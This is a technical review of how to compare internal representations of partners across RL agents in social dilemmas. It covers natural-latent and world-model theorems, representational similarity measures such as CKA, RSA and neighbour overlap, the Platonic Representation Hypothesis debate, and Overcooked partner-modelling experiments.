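Suppose half the partners play tit for tat, never forgiving a defection, and the other half forgive 70% of defections. Toy agents A and B each test a new partner by defecting twice, look at its two responses, and then settle on one way of playing. A single forgiven defection proves that the partner is the forgiving kind. Agent A, which counts both responses, recognises a forgiving partner 91% of the time. Agent B, which keeps only the later response, does so 70% of the time. Recognising a forgiving partner is worth 0.8 points per round, because always defecting against it earns 3.8 and cooperating earns 3. Training with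 these partners would therefore favour keeping a count, specifically of forgiven defections. Every partner returns cooperation for cooperation, so those moves don't help tell the two kinds apart.

An agent has no such reason when its partner's generosity doesn't depend on what the agent does. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) point out in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* that the best reply to a partner who always cooperates is to defect. The same is true of any partner whose moves don't depend on the agent's, including the 80% and 20% types above. The partner's type is a natural latent for prediction, but an agent that only has to choose its moves could ignore the type, because it would defect against both. An agent that also has to estimate its future reward would still need to know the type.

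Glynatsi and Knight also tested whether longer memory helps against a mixed set of opponents. They drew 152 random pairs of opponents who respond only to the previous round. For each pair, they optimised one strategy with the same short memory and another, called Gambler, that also remembers the opponent's first two moves. Gambler never did worse and often did better, presumably because the opening moves help it tell the two opponents apart. Gambler doesn't keep a running count, though, so an agent with good reason to identify its partner doesn't have to do so by counting.

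Successful reciprocity does not require a player to act on the count. In the simpler game with *b* and *c*, Glynatsi and colleagues work out which strategies with a memory of two moves can sustain full cooperation. For histories with one cooperation and one defection, their condition depends only on the average of the probabilities of cooperating after CD and after DC, so a player may treat the two orders alike, as agent A does, or differently. They also note that a player that counts over a fixed window has to remember the exact sequence to know which move to drop when a new one arrives. A recurrent network that acts only on a two-move count would therefore still need to store the order of those moves.

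### Must a capable agent model its partner?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and its rules do not change. The agent receives a goal as an input, and a goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines every transition probability *P* in the environment, with an error of at most

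√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. If the environment includes a partner, one could ask the agent to bring about either "the partner forgives at most 20 of the next 50 defections" or "the partner forgives more than 20". A competent agent will pursue the likelier option, so one can estimate how often the partner forgives by varying the number. If the partner forgives half the time, the agent is optimal and the goals have 51 steps, the error in this estimate is at most 0.1.

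The theorem covers few of the agents in social dilemma experiments. Most have a single goal, to score points, and their play against a forgiving partner would show only which of the three ranges in the table above contains *g*. A partner's hidden disposition violates the assumption that the agent can observe everything, and a partner that is learning violates the assumption that the rules stay fixed. Richens and colleagues also show that when agents' goals concern only the next step, even optimal behaviour may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

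The recovery procedure uses only the agent's policy, not its activations, so two networks with the same policy yield the same recovered model, however different they are inside. This applies to toy agents B and C when both play tit for tat. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model for anything, such as planning.

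### Transducers

Some theoretical work does compare internal structures. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) represents an agent's model of its environment as a transducer, a system with hidden states that takes in actions and produces observations with certain probabilities. A tit-for-tat partner, for example, is a transducer with two states, one for each move the other player might have made last. Many transducers can produce the same behaviour, because adding duplicate states doesn't change it. Cifuentes asks whether all transducers with the same behaviour simplify to a common minimal one, so that learners who model the same environment would have at least that structure in common.

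Transducers don't generally have a common minimum, even when the simplification allows a margin of error. But predictive transducers, a narrower class, always have one, and so do linear transducers, a wider class.

The states of a *predictive* transducer contain no information about the future beyond what the visible history provides. In the minimal one, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they imply the same predictions. For the partner that is either 80% or 20% cooperative, this happens when both histories have the same surplus of cooperations over defections. An agent using the minimal transducer must therefore give every past move equal weight. For the partner that repeats its previous move with probability 0.9, only the last move matters, so the agent should ignore all earlier moves. If separate runs discounted the past to the same degree, this could simply be because they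 had the same partners.

*Linear* transducers have a vector as their state, and each new pair of action and observation transforms it linearly. One can rewrite any standard transducer as a linear one, but linear ones may also have negative numbers in place of probabilities. Minimal linear transducers with the same behaviour are identical up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. For the 80% or 20% partner, the state needs only two numbers, the joint probabilities of the history so far with each type. Another agent could store two different mixtures of these numbers, and a linear map would translate between the two agents' states. The map may stretch some directions more than others, so the distances between histories need not match. A linear probe might not find the partner's record in either agent, because the surplus of cooperations is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio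 of the two probabilities.

Cifuentes then considers learners whose predictions differ slightly. Their minimal linear transducers remain close in structure, with an error proportional to the difference in predictions if that difference is small enough. Minimal predictive transducers need a stricter condition, that predictions be close after *every* possible history, including very unlikely ones. Without it, two behaviours can become arbitrarily similar overall while their minimal predictive transducers still match poorly. This could easily matter in social dilemmas, where agents that nearly always cooperate rarely see the histories that follow a defection. Two runs could therefore agree on almost every game but represent defection quite differently.

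These results support convergence in neural networks only if the networks contain such transducers, ideally close to minimal ones. Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive structure inside transformers, but knows of none that found linear transducers. Cifuentes suggests training networks on data from a known linear transducer and then looking for that transducer in their activations.

### Same function, different geometry

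We should not expect two agents to place partner histories at the same distances from each other, because these distances can change without affecting behaviour. Toy agent C stores the partner's earlier move in one unit and the last move in another. Multiplying the first unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves C's behaviour unchanged. But it moves CC and DC from 1 apart to 10 apart, while CC and CD stay 1 apart.

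Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze how much hidden activations can differ between linear networks with one hidden layer that solve the same task. Such a network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output W₂W₁*x*. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. Unless Q only rotates or reflects, it generally changes the similarities between hidden activations. Among all the solutions with the lowest possible training error, these similarities can take almost any form. Braun and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that perfectly classifies items in a hierarchy while its hidden activations for those items trace the outline of an elephant.

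Nonlinear networks can also change their hidden representations while giving the same answers. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network still gave every training image the same label as before.

The freedom disappears in solutions that minimise the size of either the weights in both layers or the hidden activations together with the output weights. In both classes of solution, the task and the data fix all the similarities. Braun and colleagues found that, in their linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards such a solution, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not.

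This proves what is possible but does not predict what training will typically produce. The digit network had orderly, task-related similarities before anyone adjusted it, and Braun and colleagues note that ordinary gradient descent may favour such solutions. If so, two agents could have matching geometries partly because their training kept the weights small, and changing that aspect of training could remove the match even with the same game and partners.

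Similar hidden activations don't imply similar behaviour either, since the output weights can turn the same activations into different actions. Even a good linear map between two agents' activations is weaker evidence than it looks, because in simulations by Braun and colleagues, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the kind of solution each had reached, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

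### Content and format

The theorems on natural latents, best replies and world models give conditions under which an agent must carry certain information about its partner, or at least behave as if it did. They do not constrain how a network arranges that information. Similarly, the result on predictive transducers determines which histories an agent must distinguish, but not where in the network it represents them.

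Only the work on linear transducers and linear networks concerns format. Minimal linear transducers agree up to a linear map, so one agent's representations can be translated linearly into another's, but the distances between representations may differ. Those distances are fixed only under the extra pressures that Braun and colleagues identify.

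## How are the internal states of two agents compared?

Toy agent A stores one number about its partner and toy agent C stores two, so researchers can't match their internal states unit by unit. Instead, they either compare how each agent arranges the same set of situations relative to one another, or fit a translation from one agent's states to the other's and check how well it works.

### Replaying the same histories to both agents

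Suppose a researcher collects *n* partner histories, shows each to both agents, and records each agent's internal state at the end. This gives two tables of numbers, X and Y, with one row per history and one column per unit. The tables can have different numbers of columns, but row *i* must come from the same history in both, because every measure below relies on that pairing.

If each agent only played its own games, their states could not be paired by situation, and a difference in what the agents had experienced could be mistaken for a difference in how they encode it. Aligning states without pairs is hard. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) tried to align networks by matching only the overall distribution of their states. On real data, this did not recover which states in the two networks corresponded, but pairing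 as little as 1% of the data fixed this. Letting the two agents play each other doesn't help either, because any agreement between their states could then be mere synchrony.

The usual solution is to record games once and replay them to every agent, including the moves attributed to that agent. But a habitual cooperator may end up in a disordered state after a replay in which "it" defected ten times in a row. It seems sensible to draw the histories from several different agents' games and to report scores separately for histories that both agents could plausibly have produced.

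### Four measures

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, people and even species. For each agent, they compute the distance between its states after histories *i* and *j*, for every pair of histories. If *d* stands for the first agent's distances and *d*′ for the second's, then

RSA = correlation between *d*(*i*, *j*) and *d*′(*i*, *j*) over all pairs *i* < *j*.

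The calculations below use ordinary (Euclidean) distances and the Pearson correlation, but other choices are common.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed *linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) for comparing neural networks. One first subtracts each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the histories. Then

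CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where YᵀX contains the dot product of every unit in one agent with every unit in the other, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 0 if no unit in one agent correlates with any unit in the other. It is 1 if the agents arrange the histories identically, apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale.

*Neighbour overlap* uses only which states are close together. Let N(*i*) be the *k* histories whose states lie nearest to that of history *i* in the first agent, and N′(*i*) the *k* nearest in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

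overlap = (1/*nk*) · Σᵢ |N(*i*) ∩ N′(*i*)|.

*Probe transfer* tests whether a linear probe trained to read a chosen variable from one agent can also read it from another. Researchers train the probe's weights *w* so that *w* · *x* approximates the variable when the first agent is in state *x*. Since the two agents' units don't correspond, they usually fit a matrix M that turns the second agent's states *y* into approximations of the first agent's, and use *w* · M*y* to estimate the variable. The score is the accuracy of that estimate.

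These measures differ in which changes they ignore, meaning which changes to an agent's states cannot alter the score:

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | ignored | ignored | not ignored |
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | not ignored |
| Neighbour overlap | ignored | ignored | not ignored |
| Probe transfer, no map | not ignored | not ignored | not ignored |
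| Probe transfer, freely fitted linear map | ignored | ignored | ignored |

Multiplying one of agent C's two units by 10 is an invertible linear map, but not a rotation or a uniform rescaling. It need not affect C's behaviour, yet it lowers C's CKA with the original agent C from 1 to 0.71. Neighbour overlap is unaffected even by some nonlinear changes, because it depends only on the order of the distances. The same is true of RSA if it correlates the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves.

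### The toy agents compared

Agent A stores the number of cooperations in its partner's last two moves, agent B stores only the last move, and agent C stores each of the two moves in its own unit. For the histories CC, CD, DC and DD, the centered column for A is (1, 0, 0, −1) and the one for B is (½, −½, ½, −½). The dot product of the two columns is 1, and their dot products with themselves are 2 and 1, so the CKA of A and B is 1²/(2 × 1) = 0.50. Each of agent C's two units has a dot product of 1 with A's, so the CKA of A and C is 2/(2√2), or 0.71.

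RSA needs the distances:

| Pair of histories | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC and CD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CC and DC | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CC and DD | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| CD and DC | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| CD and DD | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DC and DD | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In A, every distance equals the average of 1 except two, one above it (CC and DD) and one equally far below it (CD and DC). B and C each put those two pairs the same distance apart, so their correlation with A is exactly zero. The full results are:

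| Agents | Linear CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.71 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.71 | 0.50 |

A linear probe can read the number of cooperations perfectly from A and C, but from B it explains only half of the variance. Neither column in the table shows this. RSA gives A and C a score of zero, and its only positive score goes to a pair that includes B. CKA rates C as equally similar to A and to B. Neighbour overlap is of little use with so few histories, because too many distances tie. It would also miss what A and C share, because A puts CD and DC at the same point, while C puts them as far apart as any two histories.

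Longer memories can lower the CKA between two agents even when one stores all the information in the other. If one agent stores the partner's last *m* moves in *m* separate units and another stores only their sum, their CKA over all possible histories is 1/√*m*. With ten moves that is 0.32, even though the sum can be computed exactly from the first agent's units. An agent that stores only the most recent of the ten moves also scores 0.32 with the first agent.

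Small choices also change the scores. Squaring the distances before correlating them raises RSA from 0 to 0.38 for A and C, and from 0 to 0.19 for A and B. The choice of histories matters more. Leaving out CD raises the CKA of A and B from 0.50 to 0.75, and with only CC and DD left, all three pairs score 1. Researchers who tested their agents only on partners that always cooperate or always defect would therefore find complete agreement among agents that store quite different information.

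RSA and CKA measure how similar two agents' overall arrangements of histories are. Decodability shows whether each agent carries a particular variable. Probe transfer in its usual form does not combine the two by testing whether both agents carry the variable in the same way, although it seems as if it should.

### When probe transfer is only decodability

We can use the probe that reads the count from agent A on agent B by first translating B's states into A's with the best-fitting linear map. The probe then gives 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 for CC, CD, DC and DD, where the true counts are 2, 1, 1 and 0. These readings explain half of the variance in the count, the same as a probe trained directly on B.

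The least-squares prediction of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the least-squares predictions. So if the first agent's probe reads the variable perfectly, translating the second agent's state and then applying that probe always gives the same answer as training a new probe on the second agent with the same histories. A good transfer score then shows only that the variable can be decoded from both agents, which two separate probes would also show.

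With too few histories, a linear map can fit perfectly even when the two agents' states are unrelated. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure which ignores every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are examples. If an agent has 128 such directions and is tested on 100 histories, a linear map can fit its states perfectly to any target, including random numbers. Fitting the map on some histories and scoring it on others avoids this problem, but the comparison still reduces to a test of decodability.

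To prevent the collapse, researchers have to hold the variable constant in the data used to fit the map. Withholding its labels isn't enough, since the map above never used them. Researchers could fit the map on histories in which all partners have cooperated equally often and only other things vary, then test it on new partners whose records differ. They would also have to restrict the map, for example to a rotation and one change of scale, because the data can't determine how an unrestricted map should treat a direction that never varied. The probe would then work only if the two agents related the partner's record to the rest of their states in the same way. Two agents could fail this test even if they carried the same information.

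A milder version lets the partner's record vary while fitting the map, then tests the map on a different kind of partner. For example, researchers could fit the map on partners that cooperate at a fixed rate and test it on partners that retaliate. Success would show that the map doesn't depend on one mix of partners, but it would still show little about distances.

Dhimoila and colleagues draw a related distinction between *translation*, where one can map one network's states onto the other's, and *concept consistency*, where individual features match one to one. They split each network's activations into features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time. Training the autoencoders to achieve one property did not reliably produce the other. In the toy example, C translates perfectly into A, but no single unit in C corresponds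 to A's count.

### How much should a measure ignore?

There is evidence against using similarity measures that ignore every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image-recognition network from different random starts, then checked whether each layer's most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 10.6% with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the pairs of weighted sums, one from each network, that correlate most strongly. It ignores all invertible linear maps, so it discards the relative size of different directions, which was one of the things these copies had in common. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well.

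Another weakness of plain CCA is that its average gives every direction equal weight. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found that many of these directions are still changing long after a network's performance has settled, which suggests that they are noise. Morcos and colleagues therefore gave more weight to directions that account for more of the network's activity.

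Comparable networks can look much less alike under stricter standards. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, searched pairs of networks for matching groups of units, one in each network, where every unit is nearly a weighted sum of the units in the other group. They found very little similarity in almost all convolutional layers, the layers that scan an image for local patterns. Both this result and the 99.3% are valid, since two corresponding layers can be more similar to each other than to any other layer and still contain few units that match this closely.

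### Finding a small variable in a large state

A social variable may take up only a small part of an agent's state, and CKA gives each direction a weight that depends on its variance. Suppose two agents move around a grid while playing with a partner. In both, position accounts for 90% of the variance in the internal state and the partner's record for the other 10%, in a separate direction, and the two agents encode position identically. If their encodings of the partner have nothing in common, their CKA is

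0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.988.

The score is 1 if the two agents' encodings of the partner match perfectly, and only about 0.01 lower if they don't match at all. Plain CCA would weight both directions equally, but it would give the same weight to every direction that was only noise.

One solution is to use regression to predict each unit's activation from the agent's own position, last action and last reward, and then compare only the residuals. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) mentions a similar correction by Cui and colleagues, which uses regression to remove the effects of shared input statistics from RSA and CKA.

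This correction can easily remove too much. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's own move and its reward reveal what the partner did. If the four outcomes of a round are equally common, a linear regression on those two quantities accounts for 98% of the variance in the partner's last move. Agent B, which stores only that move, would then appear to store almost nothing about its partner. The correction is safer for older moves, or in games where rewards arrive late or are very noisy.

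The other solution is to compare only the part of the state that encodes the variable. If researchers train a separate probe on each agent and correlate the outputs, accurate probes will agree because both are trained to predict the same variable. Researchers can learn more by averaging each agent's states over all histories with the same count and comparing how the averages are arranged. For instance, the averages might be evenly spaced in one agent but closer together at high counts in another.

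Comparing average states can mislead too. In the toy example, the average states for counts of 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 2 in A; 0, ½ and 1 in B; and (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1) in C. Each set is evenly spaced on a straight line, so every pair of agents has a CKA of 1. But B is never in state ½, which is the average of one history it stores as 0 and another it stores as 1. A comparison of averages should therefore be reported with each agent's decodability.

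### Shuffled histories

A similarity score means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline shuffles the rows of one table, so that each state of the first agent is paired with the second agent's state for some other history. Any remaining similarity is due to chance.

After shuffling, neighbour overlap averages *k*/(*n* − 1), while CKA's average depends on how many dimensions the states occupy. Shi and colleagues give it as √(*pq*)/(*n* − 1), where *p* and *q* are the effective dimensions of the two agents' states. The effective dimension equals the number of directions when the states vary equally along all of them. For two agents with 100 effective dimensions each, tested on 501 histories, chance alone gives an average CKA of 0.20. An agent with a wider network can therefore look more similar to others just because its states occupy more dimensions.

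For the toy agents, the average score expected by chance is 0.33 for A and B and 0.47 for the other two pairs. Two-thirds of all shuffles reach the observed score for A and B (0.50) and for B and C (0.71), and one-third do for A and C. With only four histories, none of these scores is evidence of similarity.

Gröger and colleagues turn this into a general correction. They shuffle the pairs 200 times, take the score *τ* that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, and replace the observed score *s* with (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or with zero if *s* is below *τ*. Researchers who compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match must also find the best match for each shuffle, because the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

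Shuffling the rows to get a baseline assumes that they are interchangeable. Successive rounds of one game are not, because the agent's state changes gradually, so a researcher should shuffle whole games. Even then, a score above the baseline shows only that some relationship exists. Two agents that process the same observations will nearly always score above it, whether or not they have learned anything. A stricter shuffle would swap states only between histories that match in position, own action and reward, which would preserve similarity due to those factors and remove only agreement about the partner.

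### Untrained networks

To find out how much of the similarity comes from learning, researchers can run the same comparison on networks with random weights. For language models this can give a startling result. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They then repeated the comparison with randomly initialised versions:

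| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The models were more similar before training than after by both measures. Network width can't fully explain this, because chance gives a neighbour overlap of only about 0.006 here. Usama and Chang conclude that the shared transformer design makes the models similar from the start, and that training then makes them less similar.

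Training may replace similarities that come from the input with learned structure, some of which may be common to all the models, so the result doesn't show that the trained models share nothing they have learned. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure how much they share. But the result does mean that a CKA of 0.6 between two trained agents is no evidence of convergence without the score for untrained agents of the same design. Image networks can behave differently. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image collections developed similar early layers, and that these were much less similar to the layers of untrained networks. They compared trained networks with untrained ones, whereas Usama and Chang compared untrained networks with each other. A study of agents could include both comparisons.

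Decodability needs the same check even when the game shows no running total, because an untrained recurrent network that receives the partner's moves usually retains some information about the last few, which fades over time.

Models' internal states can also be highly similar on problems they fail to solve. In the same study, CKA was 0.897 on problems that most models failed and 0.830 on those that most models solved, though mathematics showed the opposite pattern. CKA also depended heavily on the layer, averaging 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly and 0.274 in the layers after.

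Usama and Chang also tested probe transfer, using probes that predict whether a model will answer a problem correctly. A probe trained on one model was right 66% of the time on another, compared with 55% when the labels were shuffled. That comparison makes the transfer look larger than it is, because always guessing the more common answer would have been right 62.9% of the time, only about three percentage points less than the probe. Similarly, if partners cooperate in 80% of rounds, a probe for the partner's next move needs to be compared with the 80% accuracy of always guessing cooperation.

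### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the interest in these measures comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which makes the bold proposal that large networks trained with different objectives, data and even types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption both result from the same events, so a good image model and a good text model should end up arranging those events in similar ways. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

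Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wider range of tasks had more similar internal representations. They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours for a caption overlapped with a vision model's nearest neighbours for the matching image.

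Huh and colleagues explain convergence partly by the number of tasks a model learns. The more tasks a representation must serve, the fewer representations are good enough, so models trained on more tasks have less freedom to differ. This gives little reason to expect convergence among small agents that each learn a single game. Huh and colleagues also note that inputs limit what can converge, since touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. Similarly, an agent that observes its partner's score and one that sees only the partner's moves may have no common way to represent the partner's welfare.

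Some critics accept the similarity but reject the interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which defends shared structure across types of input, argues that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events in the world, because such a distribution is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a better account of what makes a state represent one thing and not another, the hypothesis may lead researchers to mistake spurious correlation for representation. It suggests looking at what the system uses its states for. For agents, that would mean showing that a shared encoding of the partner affects how they play.

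The more immediate dispute is about the measurements. Huh and colleagues based their main results on neighbour overlap. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and largely removed the upward trend with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

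Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for that pattern. Suppose each item has a few attributes, and each model represents the item as a weighted sum of directions for those attributes. Items that share many attributes will be neighbours in any good model, but the exact distances depend on the weight each model gives each attribute. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. If the same is true of agents, they will agree most about the histories that were common in their training.

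### Different tests of the same models

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues applied their ranking of tests by strength to this dispute. The ranking is a lattice, an ordering in which some pairs of tests are not comparable. The part of it that matters most here is a chain:

| The two models must agree on | A score of this kind |
|---|---|
| All distances | |
| All distances, up to overall scale | Linear CKA |
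| All distances, up to scale and an added constant | RSA with Pearson correlation of squared distances |
| The order of all distances | RSA with rank correlation |
| Each item's ranking of the others by distance | |
| Each item's *k* nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap |

If two agents agree exactly on one row, they must also agree on every row below it, but they may still differ on the rows above. The Platonic hypothesis amounts to a claim about the top row, though its main evidence comes from the bottom row.

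Shi and colleagues also question the evidence *against* convergence of the overall geometry. Gröger and colleagues had corrected the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. The threshold for that correction depends on the layers with the largest effective dimension, and in some model families these dimensions grow with size at least as fast as the raw similarity does. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correlation between size and CKA was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it, though with only three model sizes, neither correlation is statistically convincing. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend had the same sign before and after correction in all four families they tested. They regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

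Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models drops sharply on larger sets of images. Shi and colleagues reproduced this result using *k* = 10 nearest neighbours: the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. But the ten nearest neighbours among 16,384 images are much closer than the ten nearest among 256, so the larger set tests similarity at a finer scale. When *k* grew in proportion to the number of images, *n*, the overlap stayed roughly stable. Scores from two studies of agents would likewise be comparable only if *k*/*n* were similar in both.

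A different test, used earlier by You and colleagues, was based on the shortest network of links that connects all the items. They inferred from it that models also share large-scale structure. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeated neighbour overlap with *k* = 1.

None of the rows in the table corresponds to linear translation. Two agents whose states differ by a strong enough uneven stretch can fail the test in every row even though their states translate perfectly into each other. Shi and colleagues observed this in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs they compared at each sample size passed their tests based on neighbours, scaled distances or CKA. With enough data, though, the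 pairs reliably agreed on the subspace their states occupied. A variable can be natural even if agents encode it at different distances, so low RSA, CKA and neighbour-overlap scores would not show that contribution history is unnatural.

Not all disagreement between models comes from the choice of test. If vision and language models differed only by a common stretching of distances, a single increasing function would convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted such functions to 136 pairs of models and found that they accounted for almost none of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, so the models order many of the distances differently. The direction of a trend can also depend on routine processing. For the BLOOMZ language models, CKA and neighbour overlap at middle depth both rose with model size when the researchers clipped extreme activations before normalising,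 but fell when they only normalised. Researchers comparing agents would do well to settle such choices before they see any scores, as Shi and colleagues did for many of their tests.

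## What have experiments found inside agents trained with partners?

Several groups have trained agents with partners and found that the agents' internal states contain information about how fast a partner works, where it is and which way it is heading. Some of these groups showed that the agents' play depends on such information. Two of the studies also report similarities, between pairs of networks or between networks and mouse brains, that are easy to mistake for convergence.

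### How fast a partner works

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, asked whether an agent would learn about its partner's abilities if nothing in its design encouraged it to. Their agents play Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two players make and serve soup. The two tasks are putting ingredients in a pot and serving the finished soup, and a partner may be quick at one and slow at the other. A partner's speed at each task depends on its cooldown, the number of timesteps it must wait between actions on that task. In training, each episode brought a new partner with two cooldowns chosen at random from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. The agent had a fixed cooldown of 2. It could decide at every step which task the partner worked on, but it never observed the partner's cooldowns directly.

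The agent was a recurrent network with 128 units. The researchers compared it with a network without memory, a recurrent network trained with only one partner, and a recurrent network trained with the full range of partners but unable to choose their tasks. Across five kitchen layouts, the full agent made more soup than the memoryless and single-partner agents and was better at giving partners the task they were faster at.

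To see what the agents had stored, Mon-Williams and colleagues ran them with 46 partners in each layout, for 20 episodes per partner. They then trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each task from the agent's internal state, averaged over the episode so far. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner, and rose most in the full agent. It was lowest in the agent that couldn't choose its partner's task, below even the agent that had trained with a single partner.

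This fits the theory of best replies, since an agent that can't choose its partner's task has less use for knowing the partner's speed. Whether the agent learned about its partner also depended on the agent's own speed. A faster agent settled on a policy that ignored the partner, and a slower one struggled to learn an effective policy at all.

The probe results are less clear-cut than they look, partly because each agent was probed on its own episodes. In the episodes of the agent that couldn't choose, the partner apparently changed tasks only once, halfway through. Until then the agent had seen the partner do only one of the two tasks, so the agent's state could not encode the partner's speed at the other, whatever the agent had learned to store. Replaying the same episodes to every agent would remove this difference.

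The single-partner agent never had a reason to tell partners apart, yet the probes could recover some information about their speeds from its state. This information may come from traces of recent inputs, which even untrained recurrent networks retain. The comparison with random numbers could not reveal whether this was the case.

The researchers also tested their probes on new episodes but not on new partners, training on 16 of the 20 episodes with each partner and testing on the other 4. If each of the 46 partners leaves the agent in its own small region of a 128-dimensional space, a linear probe can learn nearly any label for each partner, even a random one. High accuracy would then show that the agent's state distinguishes the partners, but not that it arranges them by speed. Training a probe to predict a random speed assigned to each partner, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, would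 test this. Two-dimensional maps of the full agent's states give some evidence of such an arrangement, since they show clear structure when coloured by the difference between the partner's two speeds.

A second experiment suggests that the agent holds an estimate of its current partner and updates it. In training, the partner's speeds could now change once during an episode. Halfway through a 600-step test episode, the researchers swapped a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving for one that was the opposite. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved the new partner mostly to serving. Its internal states also moved to roughly the region they occupy when the agent has had that kind of partner from the start. An agent that only totalled its partners' behaviour since the start of the episode would have kept favouring the old assignment for some time.

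A partner's speed is a lasting trait that any long stretch of play reveals. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, such traits are more likely than a running total to be natural latents, so speed would be a sensible first variable to compare across runs.

### One network per kitchen

The paper's "20 seeds" per partner randomised the starting states of 20 evaluation episodes, not separate training runs. Mon-Williams and colleagues ran the whole training process five times in each kitchen layout and kept the run with the highest average reward. The probe results for the full agent therefore describe five networks, each trained in a different layout.

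Keeping the best run makes sense for testing whether an agent *can* learn to model its partner, but it can make the encoding look more common than it is. Suppose that only half of all runs learn to encode the partner's speed, and that those runs earn more reward than the rest. The best of five runs would then encode it 97% of the time, and all five chosen networks would encode it, as observed, 85% of the time.

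The researchers trained and tested each probe on the same network, so they did not compare encodings across networks. The four runs they set aside in each layout would be ideal for that comparison, because all five runs of a layout share the kitchen, the range of partners and the architecture, and differ only in their seed.

Mon-Williams and colleagues leave a related test, transferring internal states between agents and tasks, to future work. For example, an agent could begin an episode with the internal state it had at the end of an earlier episode with the same partner. If it adapted faster than an agent starting from scratch, the stored state would be useful to it. To transfer states between two separately trained agents, researchers would first have to fit a mapping from one agent's states to the other's.

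### Partners the agent cannot see

In a third experiment, the agents were blind, receiving only their own position, their orientation and the object they held. The researchers varied how reliably the partner prepared ingredients by making some share of its actions random. Recurrent agents trained with many such partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, against 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

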